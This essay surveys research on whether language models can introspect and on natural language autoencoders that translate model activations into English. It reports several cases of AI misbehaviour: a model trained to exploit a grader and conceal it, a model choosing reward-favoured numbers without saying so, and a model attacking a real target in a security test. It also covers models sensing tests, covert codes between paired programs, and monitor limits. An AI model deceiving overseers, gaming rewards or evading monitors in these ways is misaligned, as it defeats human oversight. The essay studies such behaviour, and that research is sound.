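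Training can also make the reports far more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a model, after a little extra training, detected up to 95.5 per cent of planted concepts and named 71.2 per cent correctly, with no false alarms. The concepts in the test had not appeared in the training. The training may have drawn out an ability that models already have but seldom use. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may instead build a new mechanism. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants accurate reports, provided that the new skill extends to states that nobody has planted. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states in some tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

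### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking someone why she did something. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended.

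The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on traces of its earlier activity. This suggests that the best models sometimes have the access to their internal states that Sarkar's argument assumes they lack. But that access can also mislead them. Like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen, the model took responsibility for a word somebody else had written, though the researcher first had to fake evidence that the model had intended it.

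### Saying and doing

People who chat with a model are more likely to ask whether it enjoys its work or feels anxious than to ask about planted concepts, and its developers have influenced the answers. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 206 models. They tested 67 of these both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning rose by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 62 of the 67 models.

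Statements about distress, loss of control or a desire for power showed no such general change, but after this training, larger models were less likely than smaller ones to agree with them. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter least willing to claim such states scored 0.19 on statements about distress when answering for themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person.

This looks a little like Max, who can call other people angry but not himself, except that Max's friends have evidence that he is angry, while the questionnaire provides no evidence that a model is distressed. Plisiecki and colleagues treat the answers as habits learned in training, and they leave open whether the training changes anything except what a model says about itself. They also cite Contreras's study of 25 models, in which the models' self-descriptions largely failed to predict their behaviour in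 open-ended tasks, and someone who had watched those models at work would probably have predicted it better.

The gap between what a model says and what it does can be serious. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a model that had attacked a real target during a security test. When the institute replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked it about such an attack separately, it often said it would be harmful.

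### Avowals or inferences?

A hungry woman who says "I'm hungry" doesn't usually work this out from her own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, because her friends can only go by signs such as her expression or what she tells them. In Finkelstein's terms, her words are an avowal and express her hunger.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) considers two other accounts of how people report their thinking. People may describe mental processes they have consciously observed, or they may infer a likely cause from what they did. Most of the models' reports fit one of these accounts better than they fit Finkelstein's. Gemini inferred its temperature from the style of a sentence, as an outsider could have done. A model that reports an unexpected thought about bread is more like someone who notices a strange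 taste in her mouth.

The weights that Plunkett's models reported are harder to classify. The models had no evidence in front of them, which is one mark of an avowal. But people can also say where they were born without looking it up, and they are repeating a fact they learned, not expressing a state of mind. The models may have stored Macbeth's preferences about ceilings as facts in much the same way.

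Lindsey describes a case that is in one respect closer to an avowal. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", because that is how people answer such questions, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because the model has not registered anything about its own state before naming it. But on Finkelstein's account, a woman who says "I'm annoyed" need not have noticed her annoyance first. The stronger reason to doubt the model's answer is that it might have written "love" just as readily if the researcher had asked it to name a word.

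A speaker can therefore avow what she feels even if she knows it no better than an outsider does. A brain scanner might one day detect annoyance more reliably than people report it, but people would still express their annoyance by saying "I'm annoyed". Conversely, a model with a good enough internal alarm could detect its own states better than any outsider without avowing anything.

An avowal also needs a state to express, and that state normally shows in other ways. A woman who says she would hate to hurt someone will usually hesitate before doing it. People sometimes act against their judgement, as Davidson's man did when he went back to move the branch, so one lapse would not prove that she had no such feeling. But if learning that the victim was real made no difference to how often she attacked, her friends would stop hearing her words as an expression of reluctance. The model in the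 institute's test may have been right that the attack would be harmful, but this judgement was about attacks and gave the researchers little idea of what the model would do.

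## Can internal states that a model does not report be translated into words?

Max did not know he was angry with his mother until his therapist noticed and told him. Researchers can try to do the same for a language model that does not report what influenced its behaviour. They have an advantage over the therapist because they can read every number the model calculates, but people cannot interpret these numbers directly. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for translating them into English, and other researchers soon questioned what the translations show.

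These methods matter more as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a program that compresses something and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is a short English text.

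The process starts with an activation, which is the list of numbers a model has calculated at one stage of processing one word. A program called the verbaliser receives the activation at a point in its instructions where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. A second program, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and estimates the original numbers. Both programs begin as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor contains only the early part of the model, up to the stage that the activation came from.

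As Anthropic explained when it announced the method, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The reconstructor provides an indirect check. The researchers score the match as

score = 1 − *E*/*E*₀,

where *E* is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt numbers, and *E*₀ is what that distance would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. If *E*₀ were 0.50 and *E* were 0.15, the score would be 0.70. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

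During training, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the numbers well, and the reconstructor gets better at using them. A description can score well without being true or even readable, and in some early experiments the text turned to gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore started both programs off with summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for straying far from the style of those summaries.

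### Right themes, wrong details

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended that line with "rabbit". But the description also quoted bits of verse that were not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the descriptions for their themes, and to trust a detail more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. This worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian. The idea that the user's first language was Russian recurred in the descriptions, even for words that came before any plausible clue in the question. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and they found questions translated into English but paired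 with answers still in the original language. The training data gave them evidence independent of the descriptions, much as Grünbaum had called for evidence about psychoanalysis from outside the consulting room.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often the details are wrong in four versions that Anthropic had released for freely available models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. In one example, the text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Even so, another model that saw only the descriptions picked out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

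Some of the unsupported claims may still be correct. The rabbit was not in the text either, because the model had yet to write it. But the three wrong names for one man were still errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained three new versions, the rate of unsupported claims rose as the score improved. A different way of scoring limited the rise and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

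A wrong name in a description usually makes little difference to its score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the rebuilt activation depended on only about 2 per cent of them. This is probably an underestimate, because a related check recovered a topic in only 28 per cent of the cases where it was known to be present. If the main test missed as much, the true figure would be about 7 per cent. Rewording a description hardly affected its score, but hiding the main content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to work mostly from the gist.

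Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between two descriptions. It favoured the original in all 320 comparisons when the alternative came from a different conversation, but only 60.2 per cent of the time when the alternative differed in a single claim. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with just 35 cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Denamganaï also assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true. If the claim was already false before it was altered, neither version was right, so the test may understate the reconstructor's accuracy.

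The two programs could also develop a private language. Dingeto trained small versions on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs of the standard training, the verbaliser came to use some false statements as a code that the reconstructor trained with it could read. A reconstructor trained separately could make little use of those statements. Little Hans had a similar private meaning for "horse". The versions Anthropic built show little sign of such a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French, the scores fell only slightly, which would be surprising if the descriptions relied on a private use of English words.

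### Recognising a patient from her case notes

Suppose Freud had written in his notes that a woman stands beside a stained tablecloth and rings for her maid, and that she does so to undo the shame of her wedding night. A colleague who knew all of Freud's patients could identify her from the description of her behaviour alone, so identifying her would not show that Freud was right about her motive.

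Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to the score in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The second part explains what the state does. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt numbers.

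A defender could reply that the reconstructor began as a copy of the model, so a false explanation should often lead it to the wrong numbers. In one of Anthropic's experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description altered the rebuilt activation enough to affect what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that words can have this effect, but point out that an explanation scores well if it brings the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals, even if it is false. They are right, but it is harder to say how often false explanations score well, because Dingeto and Denamganaï tested claims about what the model had read, not claims about what it was doing with it.

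There is also some reason to distrust the verbaliser's explanations in particular. It learned to write them from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, much as an analyst learns to interpret patients in the terms of one school. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for those guesses was deliberately leading. An analyst may also put an idea into a patient's head by asking about it, but nobody asks the verbaliser questions, so its mentions of Russian did not come from a hint by the researchers. They also trained versions that do answer questions. One of these, given an activation from a conversation about getting past electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names.

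Asking the model whether a description is right would not settle the question, just as a patient's agreement does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model could infer its answer from the conversation afterwards, or answer dishonestly.

This is a particular problem when researchers want to know what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them referred to a test. In seven of 16 sets of tests, more than 5 per cent of conversations were counted although the model never voiced a suspicion. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the questions more realistic.

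Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use. The difference might reflect that a question looks artificial or is laid out like an exam, rather than any belief about being tested. In the original study, two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met the standard, which supports their caution. In both, the user was designing tests for AI models, so the descriptions apparently reflected the topic of the conversation.

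The researchers had stronger evidence when they tested a model whose hidden behaviour was already known. Its developers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI investigator equipped with the verbaliser could discover the underlying cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data. That is good evidence that the descriptions can lead to the truth, but researchers can't check them against a known answer when the hidden behaviour wasn't trained in deliberately.

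### Changing the state

Researchers can come close to changing one internal state of a model while leaving the rest as it was. To test a description of that state, they use it to predict how the change will affect the model's behaviour, then make the change and watch what the model does. An analyst cannot remove Max's anger in this way and see whether he turns up at the airport.

Šekrst and Geld base such a test on an experiment by the researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and thought the model first worked out Texas and then Austin. If so, replacing the internal pattern for Texas with one for California should make the model answer "Sacramento", and it did. The prediction would probably have failed if they had misunderstood the pattern, so they could test their interpretation without asking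 the model whether it agreed.

A natural language autoencoder makes such changes easier to design, because researchers can edit the description. In the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into two sets of numbers, and the researchers calculated the difference between them, *Δ*. They then changed the model's own activation *h* at the line break to

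*h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ and ‖*Δ*‖ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space, and *α* sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". It worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

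This is weak evidence about planning, since adding numbers associated with "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it background instructions that included a formula rewarding even ones. It nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change had less effect. The edit did not name the numbers the model then chose, so it cannot have worked simply by putting them into its output.

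This is close to what de la Puente had in mind, because something influenced the model, the model did not mention it, and someone else put it into words and tested that description. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the model may have treated the change like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that information about the reward affected the choice, but not that the model had a belief about the reward. For someone who only wants to know what influenced the model, evidence of that effect may be enough.

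Adding a state and removing one also test different things. If adding a state changes what a model does, the state can influence the model, but it may not have influenced the original answer. To find that out, researchers need to remove the state and see whether the answer changes. Swapping "reward" for "penalty" partly removes one state and partly adds another.

In April's case, the test could distinguish between two descriptions with the same score. Both mention her unfamiliar surname, but in one the model is marking her down for it, and in the other the model is taking care to spell it correctly. If researchers remove the state and April moves up the ranking, the first description is probably right. If she stays last and the model starts misspelling her name, the second is probably right.

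Šekrst and Geld want researchers to test at least a sample of explanations like this. They also want each description to separate what identifies a state from what it supposedly does, and to mark any untested explanation as a hypothesis. Tests should be stricter when someone stands to lose more from a wrong explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat the descriptions as hypotheses and checked their main examples by other means, so the disagreement is largely about what happens when other people use the method without those checks.

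The checks are hard to keep up when a company monitors a model in daily use. In an invented example, a monitor reads 10,000 conversations, and in ten of them the model is hiding something serious. If the monitor detects eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it misses two serious cases and raises about 208 alarms. Somebody then has to investigate every alarm, although about 200 are false.

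The verbaliser can also miss things because it writes about 500 words or word-parts for each activation, so it can cover only part of a long conversation. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the verbaliser's descriptions of 50 sampled points contained less suspicion than the model had openly written down.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, judged in December 2026 that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of how a model works has been hard to reach. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this translation, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

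### Concepts without a word

In some networks, the number from one unit may mean something by itself, although Lucie's bank told her that this was not true of its own network. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, examined a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimated in October 2026 that about 70 per cent of them have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's units. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a unit may do something different in combination with others.

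Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider the possibility that some of a model's states cannot be put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Their scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that the descriptions fail to recover 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some or all of the rest could still be expressible in words, since the descriptions are short and the reconstructor makes mistakes.

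Researchers can try to add a word where none exists. In 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues gave a model a new word and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a kind of behaviour such as giving wrong answers. When they asked the model what the word for wrong answers meant, it described answers that were not complete, coherent or meaningful. To check a definition, they gave it to the model in place of the new word and looked at whether the model still behaved that way.

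Some definitions passed even though people could see no connection between the words and the behaviour. These definitions would help someone control the model but not understand it. Hewitt and colleagues also started mostly with behaviour that people can already describe, such as flattery or short answers, so the experiment shows more about whether a model can explain a new word than whether it has concepts that people lack.

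Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that were not typical of human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. They then found positions in which each pattern affected AlphaZero's choice of move, and gave these positions as puzzles to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

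The study had only four players, so practice might explain some of the improvement, and a player can learn to find AlphaZero's moves without understanding the idea behind them. But nobody had to name the concepts to teach them. A grandmaster who had learned one might explain her move better by setting up another position that shows the same concept than by looking for a word.
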